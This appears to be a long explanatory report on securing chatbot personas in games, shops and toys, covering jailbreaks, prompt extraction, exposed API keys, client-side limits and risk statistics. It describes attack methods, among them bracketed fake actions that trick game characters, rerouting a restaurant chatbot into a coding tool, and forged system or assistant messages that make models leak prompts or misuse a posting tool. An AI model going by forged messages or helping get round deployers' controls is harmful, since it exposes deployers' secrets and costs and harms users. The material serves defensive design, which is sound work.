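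Choosing a smaller or specialised model reduces the abilities behind the persona. A jailbreak can't make a model write code if it never learned to program. The strongest models, by contrast, keep most of their abilities when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaking reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's performance by an average of 33.1%, but reduced that of Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by only 7.7%.

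A small general-purpose model has fewer capabilities to expose, but it is often worse at staying in its role. In Lei and colleagues' tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 refused 19% of plain off-topic questions and 1% of disguised ones. Small models are also less engaging to talk to and may misunderstand players.

A deployer can instead train an existing model to do only its job. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model was supposed to do six kinds of language task and refuse other requests. With only a system prompt, it refused 70% of requests for mathematics and programming, and 42% of other kinds of unwanted request. After further training on examples of good answers and of refusals to mathematics and programming requests, it refused 95% of requests for those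 two subjects, and its score on the permitted tasks nearly doubled. But it refused only 28% of the other unwanted requests, because it had learned to refuse the subjects in its examples rather than everything outside its job. Training on more varied examples helped a great deal.

A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept a request, caught 100% of one kind of unwanted request and 91% of the other, but it also rejected 19% of legitimate requests. These were small models from a few years ago, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Most of these methods require access to the model's internals, which a deployer using a model through an API usually doesn't have.

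**Choosing replies from a fixed set** goes much further. The model still interprets what the player says, but it outputs only the number of a line that a writer has already approved. A player can't persuade it to produce Python or a slur if neither is on the list. Secrets are slightly less safe, because if the model has been given the murderer's identity, a player could ask it to pick one greeting for Sarah and another for Mark. With 200 lines, each reply can carry up to 7.6 bits of information (log₂ 200), which is more than enough to name a suspect. The model that picks the line therefore shouldn't be given the secret either.

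Relying on fixed replies has serious drawbacks. Someone has to write all the lines, and the shopkeeper loses the ability to answer questions nobody foresaw, which is why most developers want a language model. A compromise is to use fixed replies only for certain subjects. Futurism found that Rufus answered messages from a user in crisis with what seemed to be a pre-written text pointing to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. A shopping assistant that declined everything except shopping would handle that situation badly. The protection was patchy, though. Rufus stopped answering questions about ropes after mentions of death or suicide, a problem Futurism had specifically raised with Amazon, but it still answered questions about some other dangerous products.

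**Limits on length** are easy to add and have a modest effect. A cap of 60 words on each reply makes it harder to get a program out of the shopkeeper, although a patient user can collect one in pieces. The cap doesn't stop the shopkeeper from using a slur or naming a murderer, since either takes only one or two words. A cap on the player's input blocks the longest and most elaborate tricks, but it also blocks an occasional long question asked in good faith.

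Keeping less of the conversation in the model's context also helps. Lei and colleagues found that one successful attempt makes the next easier. After an HR assistant built on Llama 3.3 had answered a single disguised question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions dropped from 99.6% to 53%. Software can remove this advantage by deleting old turns from the context or starting afresh after a suspicious exchange. The drawback is that game characters lose track of recent events, so a shopkeeper might forget that the player saved his daughter ten minutes ago.

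### "They could get it anyway"

All of these measures cost money or make the product worse, and there is a respectable argument for not bothering. It goes roughly like this:

1. The product uses a model that anyone can already use directly, often free of charge.
2. Someone who breaks the persona gets only what that model would have given them elsewhere.
3. A product does harm only if it gives people something they could not otherwise have had.
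4. So a broken persona does no harm, and the deployer needn't spend money preventing it.

This is hard to answer for general knowledge. Dror and Lanyado, who were alarmed by the Molotov recipe, acknowledge that people can often get one from other models with a little testing. An adult who gets the recipe from a shopping assistant in private has gained little.

Many products run a model that is also available to the public, but some run a custom or privately licensed one. Even when the model is public, a product built on it can expose more than the public service does. The version inside the product may have different settings, since Google Cloud, for instance, lets deployers loosen some of its filters. It may also lack checks that the provider has built into its own app.

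The third premise causes most of the trouble, because it looks only at what the person asking could have obtained.

Even when a game's model is publicly available elsewhere, the deployer pays for what people do with it through the game. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a general service other software can call. Of these, 93% dated from 2026. About half used at least one of the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT, so the study isn't evidence that people are exploiting game characters this way on a large scale. But it does show that many programmers will go to some trouble to use a publicly available model without paying or to get around its limits. They would have the same motive to exploit a game's shopkeeper if he ran on a model they would otherwise have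 to pay for.

**Who is listening** matters because bystanders have not asked to hear the model's output. Someone who gets a chatbot to tell an obscene joke at home has chosen to hear it, but when a Fortnite player does the same, the rest of the squad may hear it too. The joke's availability elsewhere does not help them.

The comparison with a general chatbot changes with the users' age. For a ten-year-old playing a game or talking to a toy, the alternative is often a scripted character, because the child may have no chatbot account and the parents may not want them to have one. Parents who allow a game have not necessarily agreed to everything the model inside it can discuss. In Tenable's example of teenagers and alcohol, a teenager who already uses a general chatbot gains little from Rufus, but one whose parents allow only the shopping app may gain quite a lot.

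**The brand's voice** is available only through the brand's own product. Gemini might repeat a swear word for anyone, but only Fortnite could deliver it live in Darth Vader's voice. A company's chatbot can also appear to make commitments on the company's behalf, as when a Chevrolet dealer's bot agreed to sell a car for one dollar.

**Private context** was never public, so the first premise does not apply to it. How much a leak matters depends on what the context contains. *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0* (Willison, 2024) quotes Malte Ubl, the technology chief of Vercel, whose product v0 builds software from a conversation. The company was at first "paranoid" about protecting its prompt and surrounded it with complicated checks. It later dropped them because Ubl thought the prompt was of little use to a competitor without the models, tests and design around it. A deployer whose prompt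 contains only a tone of voice and some rules can reasonably take the same view. But the prompt for Sarah's game contains the solution, and one player who extracts it can post it for everyone. If the context includes a customer's address or order history, a leak may harm someone who has never used the chatbot.

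## Attacker reach: how many people can try, how often, and who hears the result

The damage from a weakness depends on attacker reach as well as on the model. Reach has five parts: how many people can use the product, how many attempts each person can make, what an attempt costs and whether the deployer can trace it, how fast a successful attack phrase spreads, and how many people see or hear the result.

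| | Single-player game | Public multiplayer match | Shop's website | Child's toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can try | Everyone who has the game | Everyone with an account, often a free one | Anyone with a browser | Whoever is in the room |
| Attempts per person | Many, especially if the player can reload a save | As many as fit into the match | Many, and a program can send them | Many, at speaking pace |
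| Cost and traceability | The price of the game; traceable if players log in | The risk of losing an account; witnesses can report | Almost nothing; hard to trace without a login | The price of the toy; the account doesn't show who spoke |
| Spread of a working phrase | Forums and videos | Forums and videos, and the whole squad may hear it at once | Forums and screenshots | Slow among small children, fast once adults post it |
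| Immediate audience | The player | The squad or the whole match | The person typing | The child and anyone nearby |

These are typical cases, and a deployer can change most of them, for instance by requiring an account.

The number of users matters partly because attackers' skill varies widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents, and its results suggest that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. A game with a million players almost certainly includes some people with that skill, while a group of a dozen employees may not.

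An attempt can cost the deployer more than it costs the attacker. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which 2,000 people emailed Fernando Irarrázaval's AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed, but they cost $500 in tokens, about 8 cents each, and the volume of email led Google to suspend an account.

*Where Winds Meet*, a free role-playing game with chatbot characters, shows how a trick spreads. The characters describe their own actions in brackets, and PCGamesN reported that players could convince a character they had completed its task by doing the same. Repeating the character's last few words back as a question also worked. *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* (GamesRadar+) traces both tricks to Reddit. The game came out on 14 November 2025, according to *How to win over the AI* (Space4Games), and by 25 November *Where Winds Meet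 players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards* (Kicevski, 2025) had described the tricks. Darth Vader's swearing was circulating within 90 minutes.

Players who tricked characters in *Where Winds Meet* gained only a character's friendship and occasional gifts. Neither trick takes any skill to copy, so anyone who read about one player's discovery could use it immediately.

### The person who provokes a reply and the people who hear it

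When someone provokes a bad reply from a chatbot on a shop's website, they are usually the only person who sees it. In a four-player squad, one player may work hard to get a character to say a slur, and the other three hear it too.

For a talking toy, ordinary questions are a greater concern than deliberate attacks. Few people can get near the toy, and most of them are not trying to break it, but a child may provoke a bad reply by accident and then hear it. Counting likely attackers would therefore understate the risk.

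Players can make a chatbot's private replies public by recording them. *RyzaChat* is a phone game in which a single player talks to Ryza, the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* series. In August 2026 its developer, SpiralAI, confirmed that players had manipulated the character into giving out-of-character, explicit or harmful replies. Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players*, says that multiple examples had appeared across social media. SpiralAI reminded players that its terms forbid such misuse and said it would work with the authorities on serious cases. This might deter players it can identify.

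The audience for a clip doesn't depend on how many people play the game, and the clip can be fake. SpiralAI also had to say that some pictures and videos of Ryza being shared were not its own, and suspected others had made them with AI. The McDonald's story spread widely although the exploit probably never happened.

### A million conversations

Suppose that each conversation has the same small probability *p* of a failure, such as a slur, and that no conversation affects any other. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* conversations go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

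1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The expected number of failures is *np*. When *p* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so the result depends almost entirely on *np*. For a million conversations it gives:

| Probability of failure per conversation | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
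| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and concludes that the model would on average produce at least one harmful output every day. The average would be one a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

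A deployer that wants at most a 1% chance of any slur in a million conversations needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million conversations. Even that may not be enough for a popular game. If that rate applied to each reply instead of each conversation, a game with the 50 million requests a day that Mian and colleagues estimated would have a 39% chance of at least one failure on any given day.

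The value of *p* also depends on the users. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people running the same program can face different failure rates because they give it different inputs. If one shop visitor in 1,000 attacks the chatbot and 1% of those attacks succeed, *p* is 1 in 100,000. If a developer puts the same chatbot in a free game where one player in ten attacks it, and the success rate stays at 1%, *p* rises to 1 in 1,000.

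### When one person keeps trying

The formula fits less well when one person repeatedly attempts the same goal, because measured success grows more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the two newer models come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

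| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

A likely reason is that some targets fall easily and others hardly ever do, so once the early attempts have succeeded against the easy targets, most later attempts are against the hard ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built on this idea with a method that lets the chance of success vary between requests. Using 100 attempts at each request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts much more accurately than a simpler method did. They also found that an attack that does worse on the first attempt can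 overtake another by the fifteenth, so a test that tries each prompt only once can rank attacks in the wrong order.

An attacker's chance of success grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but it still grows. Anyone who can press a "try again" button 15 times is roughly ten times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 as someone who tries once, and about six times as likely against GPT-5.6 Sol.

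### Half an hour after somebody posts a phrase

Attempts also stop being independent when people share phrases that work, which is more dangerous. Once such a phrase is public, it raises *p* for everyone until the deployer blocks it.

Suppose a game handles 100,000 conversations in 30 minutes and normally fails in one of them. At the start, someone posts a phrase that causes a failure 25% of the time. The share of conversations that include the phrase climbs steadily from zero to 4%, averaging 2%. Players therefore try it 2,000 times and succeed 500 times. The failure rate for the half hour is about 1 in 200, roughly 500 times the usual rate. If every success happens in a squad of four, 1,500 bystanders hear the result.

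The copying rate is the least certain of these illustrative numbers. At a tenth of that rate there would still be 50 failures.

A fix after 15 minutes instead of 30 would cut the total from 500 failures to 125, because most of the copying happens late. Epic's first Vader hotfix reportedly took 30 minutes, which was fast for a software company, but in this example all 500 failures would already have happened by then.

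Dependence between failures also makes quiet periods misleading. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, and on one day in 50 users share an attack phrase that works, causing 500 failures before the deployer fixes the problem. That averages 10 failures a day, the same as independent failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Independent failures would occur nearly every day, so the deployer would soon know their rate. But when the failures all come from shared phrases, 98% of days have none, and a week-long trial has an 87% chance of finding none.

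### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at launch from a much smaller test in which none had occurred.

A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt it refuses once might produce a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. A test that records only "refused" for two prompts can't show whether one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

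The method measures this probability, *p*, for each prompt in a test set and takes the ten highest values. It converts each value to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots the scores against the logarithm of how rare such bad prompts are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records, gives reasons to expect these points to lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate for the worst prompt in 100,000, even if the test set had only 1,000.

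The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

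They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across up to 500,000 requests, using a version of the earlier formula that gives each request its own probability. Forecasts based on 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is too imprecise to promise a client fewer than ten failures, but a deployer could use such a forecast as a warning that failures are likely after launch even if testing found none.

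Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate with access to the model's token probabilities. A smaller test sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that test, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

The main limitation for public products is that Jones and colleagues drew their test and launch prompts from the same source. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt, though they say real attackers may. If nobody in the test sample writes an action in brackets, as players did in *Where Winds Meet*, developers can't learn about that attack from the ten worst prompts.

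Work in 2026 has improved the measurements more than it has solved this problem. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails more often, and then correct for the difference. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples but requires the model's files. In their results, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74% when asked each one 10,000 times. Innocent changes of wording also mattered. One raised another model's chance of complying with a request for demeaning advice from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

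*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long answers, which matters to a deployer that pays by the token. The estimates used as few as 200 prompts and required only the ability to send prompts and read replies. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with another model, and the paper warns that the results don't estimate how often the behavior happens in real use.

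OpenAI has tried the most realistic approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the actual rates. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. For that model, assuming that no rate would change was about as accurate overall, but the simulation was more accurate for most of the behaviors whose rates changed substantially.

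A deployer could use the same technique when its provider replaces a model, but only if it has old conversations to replay. Epic would have very few because it keeps only reported exchanges, and a product that has not launched has none. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats was a weaker but still useful substitute for ChatGPT's own traffic. However, such a collection may not resemble players' conversations with a game character.

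Replaying also keeps the users' words fixed, but real users would respond differently to the new model. The researchers acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among one million.

### What a few thousand test prompts can establish

If a test of *n* independent, representative prompts finds no failures, the deployer can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. By the same formula, if *p* were 3/*n*, only about 5% of such tests would find no failures.

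A test of 3,000 prompts with no failures therefore supports a claim that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. That rules out frequent failures, but a million conversations could still produce nearly 1,000 of them. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the test has a 97% chance of finding no failures. To support a claim that *p* is below 1 in 100 million, the deployer would need to test about 300 million prompts with no failures.

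Cleverer sampling can reduce the number of tests needed to measure a rare failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million ordinary samples. But failures cluster around certain inputs. In one family of arithmetic problems, about 82% of a model's mistakes occurred when the fraction in the question was 2/7. By sampling such inputs more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer samples. However, they worked with math templates whose variations a program can list in full, which is impossible for everything a player might say to a shopkeeper.

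Most testers of embedded models write hostile prompts rather than representative ones, and Zhao explains why the two kinds of test serve different purposes. Hostile prompts expose faults that the developer can repair, but their failure rate doesn't show how often customers will run into trouble. Representative prompts give a better estimate of that frequency but expose fewer new faults.

For ordinary software, the failure rate often matters most. Zhao cites an old study of IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. A company can sensibly leave many such faults unfixed. Leaving rare faults in an embedded model would be risky, because a phrase that ordinary customers would never type can become common the day after somebody posts it. It is therefore worth testing the model with a few thousand hostile prompts, even though they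 can't establish a failure rate.

The 6,000 failed attempts on Irarrázaval's assistant are encouraging in the same limited way. If they were a fair sample of future attacks, the success rate would probably be below 1 in 2,000. But they don't represent people who haven't tried yet, and Willison warns that somebody with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

### Releasing in stages

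A staged release opens the product to a small share of users first and expands if little goes wrong. Developers can then see how real users behave and adapt, rather than relying on testers' guesses, while the immediate audience is still small. Choosing these users at random is better than taking volunteers, who may be unusually friendly or unusually keen to break things.

The arithmetic also helps decide how much larger each stage can be than the last. After *n* conversations with no failures, the failure rate *p* could still be about 3/*n*. If the next stage has ten times as many conversations, it could produce up to about 30 failures, whatever the size of the first stage. If it has only twice as many, the limit is about six. These limits assume that the deployer notices every failure. If it notices one in ten, the limits rise to about 300 and 60.

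Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast during a release. The highest elicitation probability found so far would show how close the model is to producing an unwanted behavior, and each day's conversations would improve the estimate. Changing the model or system prompt makes the earlier evidence weaker, so the deployer may need to return to a smaller release stage.

The months when creators could test Epic's island characters but not publish them were something like a first stage. *RyzaChat* launched only in Japan, with a version for other countries planned for later. Whatever the reason for that order, SpiralAI learned about the explicit replies before the wider release.

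A small first release stage gives weaker evidence about attackers than about ordinary users. A streamer has less reason to spend time breaking a character that few people can meet, and someone who finds a good trick early may save it for launch day. Deployers also lose publicity by releasing slowly, which matters when the attraction is that everyone can talk to Darth Vader on the same day.

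## Who can call the model and write into its context

A deployer can reduce an attacker's reach through access control, which means rules on who may call the model, how often and with what input. Software outside the model enforces these rules, so a player who manages to talk a character out of its role still can't exceed the request limit on a properly written server. When access control fails, it is usually because the developer put the rule, or the password it depends on, on a device the user controls.

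### The provider's key

Anyone who copies a deployer's key can use the model at the deployer's expense, without the app or its system prompt. Copying the key is fairly easy if the app contains it. The owner of a phone can route its traffic through a program that displays each request, including the key, in readable form. Encryption between the phone and the server doesn't prevent this, because the owner controls one end of the connection.

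In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 444 free iPhone apps that had working language-model features. They sent each app a test message, captured the resulting request, then replayed it from a computer with harmless new text. The model answered for 282 of the apps (64%).

| What the traffic exposed | Apps | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's key | 54 | Call the provider's models directly |
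| A developer's server that asked for no credentials | 92 | Call the model through that server |
| A session token that still worked | 136 | Call the model through that server until the token expires |

Most of the developers in the last two rows had followed the usual advice to keep the key on a server, but their servers passed on requests from strangers. In 28 of the 54 apps that exposed a key, the same request also contained the system prompt, because the app assembled the whole context on the phone.

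The 64% figure isn't a reliable estimate for well-known games or shops, because the researchers found the apps by searching for terms such as "GPT" and "AI chatbot", and the median exposed app had only 16 ratings, though one had more than 2.3 million. The researchers also could not read the traffic of 85 apps, which may have had the same flaws.

The researchers told the developers and repeated the requests 90 days later. Their summary counts 28% of the apps as fixed and 72% as still exploitable, but their detailed results show that only 66 apps (23%) still answered. Most of the others had gone offline or returned errors. The 28% is probably too high as well, because 51 of those 78 apps had only rejected a three-month-old token and might still accept a fresh one. The other 27 were clearly fixed, as 15 developers revoked their keys and 12 began asking for credentials.

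A company can also expose a model through a key it published years ago for something else. According to ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026), developers traditionally treated certain Google keys as low-risk identifiers and left them in their apps, but some of these keys can now also give access to Gemini. The security company CloudSEK found 32 such keys in 22 Android apps with over 500 million users combined. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* reports more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 apps, but that is an upper limit because many of those keys won't give access to Gemini. Developers can prevent the problem by restricting each key to the service it was made for.

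Developers who check only their source code can miss exposed keys. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 10 million web pages as a browser would load them and found 1,748 credentials for 14 providers of cloud, payment and other services. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the compiled files that the site sends to visitors. Many of the credentials stayed exposed for months or years.

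The system prompt is also a bad place for a key. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found access secrets in 1.6% of the cases it analyzed. It describes a popular travel app whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt so that the model could plan routes. The model only needs to request a route, and the deployer's software can add the key when it passes the request to the mapping service.

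Some developers exposed their keys by following a supplier's instructions. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) found 22 Android keyboard apps that had all exposed a key in the same way, and traced this to sample code from the company that supplied the AI feature.

### What a session proves

A session lets the server recognize a series of requests as coming from the same user. When a player signs in, the server issues a token, a long string that the app attaches to every later request. (This kind of token is unrelated to the tokens that a model reads.) With each request, the server should check that the token is genuine and hasn't expired.

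Gao and colleagues found 30 apps whose tokens still worked after 90 days. Thirteen used fixed tokens that never expired, and five used tokens with no expiry date. Six used tokens with lifetimes of at least 100 days, including a popular app whose token was valid for 100 years. Five servers did not enforce the expiry date, and one of these accepted a one-hour token more than four months after it expired.

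Many products let people try the chatbot without an account, and guest sessions are much harder to control. Ibrahim and colleagues ran an automated tool on 2,950 Android apps, and for 120 of them it wrote a working program that used the model without the app. For about 40 apps, the program got around the free allowance by requesting a new token from the app's own sign-up system whenever the old one ran out.

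A limit of five free questions per guest barely restricts use if a program can become a new guest in a second. The deployer can require an account that costs money or takes effort to create, or set a combined limit for all guests. Phone platforms also offer checks that a request comes from an unmodified copy of the app. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend these only in addition to checks on the server. Some of the apps they studied signed each request with a secret calculation, but in 11 cases the researchers bypassed this by making the app do the calculation for them.

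Deployers should also switch off the server when they withdraw a product. Two of the apps were no longer in Google's store, but their servers still responded to questions.

### Chipotle's Pepper in a coding tool

A post that went viral in March 2026 appeared to show Pepper, the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, writing Python. Fast Company, citing the trade publication CIO, reported that Chipotle spokeswoman Sally Evans said the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not code.

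*Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026), published by Gizmodo in June, gives a very different account. It reports that developers had found Pepper could answer complex coding questions. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window communicated with the server and wrote software that sent requests there directly, with no API key. Rob Dezendorf then connected the server to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, to make ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed its system so that this no longer worked.

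The March post could have been fake even if Pepper could write code. But Evans also denied that Pepper could write code at all, which can't have been true in June if ChipotlAI Max worked as described. Gizmodo's account is more detailed and names the developers, whose code was public. Chipotle's change also suggests that there was a route to close. But Wright doesn't describe testing the tool, and says that Pepper ran on Amelia, a conversation system it had used since before ChatGPT existed. Amelia would be unlikely to write Python unless somebody had since added a newer model. Developers therefore probably did reroute Pepper's back end, but it is somewhat less certain that Pepper was good at programming.

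Dezendorf also published a guide to doing the same with the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. The lawyers Wright consulted thought it highly unlikely that using Pepper this way broke the federal anti-hacking law, since the chatbot was free and open to the public. They saw more legal risk in Dezendorf inviting others to do it, and thought Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, though damages would be hard to quantify.

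A deployer in Chipotle's position can't keep the route secret for long, because every visitor's browser uses it. It can make the route less useful to outsiders by requiring a session, limiting each session to the number of messages a customer might plausibly send, and adding the system prompt on the server. A coding tool often makes dozens of long requests for one task, so a limit that no customer would notice could make the route unusable for coding.

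### Limits on requests, spending and age

Ibrahim and colleagues also examined 181 Android apps by hand and got around at least one restriction in 127 of them. Of 68 apps that limited message length, 63 enforced the limit only in the text box, and the researchers evaded it every time by sending requests without using the box. The other five checked the length on the server, and those limits held.

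Other limits failed for similar reasons. Thirteen apps set the maximum reply length in a request sent from the phone, where the researchers could raise it. Six showed free users only part of an answer that the phone had already received in full. Of 115 apps with payment limits, 95 let the researchers keep asking questions without paying, in some cases because the app counted questions on the phone.

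The app should therefore send only the player's words and the session token, and the server should add everything else: the system prompt, the choice of model and the maximum reply length. The app can still show a character counter to help honest players.

Apps commonly limit requests by giving each account an allowance of *b* requests that refills at *r* per minute. One account can then make at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* minutes. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 2, a player can ask ten questions in quick succession but no more than 130 in an hour. Someone with *k* accounts can make *k* times as many requests, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

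Counting requests is also a poor way to control costs, because the deployer usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, 50 separate one-question conversations use 10,000 tokens, while one conversation of 50 exchanges uses 255,000 (200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50)). Discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in price, but it is still better to limit each player's tokens or spending as well as their requests.

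A cap on the whole account protects the deployer from an enormous bill. In an incident report that both Gao and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues cite, the security company Sysdig estimated that stolen model access could cost more than $46,000 a day. But if one abuser uses up the shared budget, the shopkeeper stops talking to everybody. Kaya and colleagues visited 200 websites with chatbot plugins and found that 37 of the chatbots they could see did not work, 13 of them because they had run out of OpenAI quota. The cause was probably neglect more often than abuse, but the effect on customers would have been the same. Per-user limits should therefore be low enough that no single user can exhaust the shared cap.

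One developer ignored the warning from Ibrahim and colleagues for several months and wrote back only after attackers had cost the app money.

**Age checks** are weaker than the other controls because signing in identifies the account, not the person holding the phone. Asking for a date of birth stops only children who answer honestly. Parental approval, which Epic requires for younger Fortnite players, is better, but a child can still use an older brother's account. The server should store the result and use it to decide whether the account can reach the model, and with which prompt and filters. If the app relies on the character to judge age from the conversation, a child can claim to be 18.

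### A conversation history that the visitor can edit

Some system has to store the conversation between turns so that it can go back into the context. The deployer's server can do this, and some providers offer to. Of the 17 website plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, eight left storage to the visitor's browser, which sent back all or part of the conversation with every new question.

None of the eight plugins checked that the conversation history was genuine, so a visitor who edited the request could change the chatbot's earlier replies or insert fake messages. In seven of the plugins, the visitor could also add system messages, which the model would treat as coming from the website's owner. In the eighth, the visitor could forge only assistant messages.

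A web archive from August 2024 contained 10,417 sites with one of the 17 plugins, and about 8,000 of those used one of the eight vulnerable plugins. Only 125 chatbots answered in the visits to 200 sites, so the number of sites open to the attack was probably nearer 5,000. By April 2025, the number of sites with these plugins in the archive had grown to 17,474.

The researchers tested the flaw on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. That rose to 56% with a forged system message and 55% with a forged assistant message. At least one method worked on 219 sites (73%).

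The researchers couldn't compare the answers with the real prompts, and a model can generate a plausible fake. But 76% of the prompts they collected contained most of a known template, so these were probably not entirely made up. The overlap also means that most of these prompts contained few secrets. The other things a visitor can do with the forged messages matter more.

### Eleven models with forged messages

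To measure this, Kaya and colleagues built a chatbot that sold water bottles and ran it on 11 models. They tried to make it reveal its system prompt, write a short program, or misuse a tool that posted notices to a company's staff. The tool was supposed to report certain topics to one channel. The attack on the tool succeeded if the chatbot used it to post an outsider's link in a channel the whole company could read.

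They tested three versions of the system prompt: a loose one, a strict one that forbade unrelated tasks, and a strict one that also explicitly forbade coding. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | System prompt | Forged system message (5 OpenAI models) | Forged assistant message (11 models) | Ordinary user message (11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the prompt | Loose | 54% | 41% | 28% |
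| | Strict | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strict, names coding | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write code | Loose | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| | Strict | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strict, names coding | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse the tool | Loose | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| | Strict | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| | Strict, names coding | 60% | 71% | 37% |

The system column covers only OpenAI's models because the other providers' interfaces accept a single system message. On the same five models, forged assistant messages produced code 52% of the time under the loose prompt, compared with 98% for forged system messages.

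A strict system prompt worked very well against visitors who tried to make the model write code or reveal the prompt by typing into the chat box, but much less well when they could also forge messages. OpenAI's ranking gives assistant messages no authority, but a model is apparently inclined to write code if one of its supposed past replies promises to do so.

A stricter system prompt did not protect the tool, and attacks through forged messages succeeded more often. The system prompt's rules covered which subjects to discuss, while the tool had separate instructions. When the researchers had a model rewrite those instructions to include explicit rules against hijacking, successful attacks fell by 40–75%. Code that allows only one channel would be a firmer safeguard.

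Each entry averages ten attempts per model with one wording of the attack, and on most models a wording worked either every time or never. An average of 59% therefore mostly means that the wording worked on about six of the 11 models, not that it worked 59% of the time on a typical model.

The paper's own discussion gives different averages in three places:

- It puts prompt extraction through assistant messages at about 30%. That is right for OpenAI's models, but the figure for all 11 is 40%.
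- It says that ordinary user messages obtained code about 20% of the time under the loose prompt. The results show 10%, all of it from two Gemini models.
- It gives a range of 20–100% for misusing the tool through user messages, depending on the provider. The results show 0–2% for OpenAI, 33–40% for Anthropic and 100% for Google.

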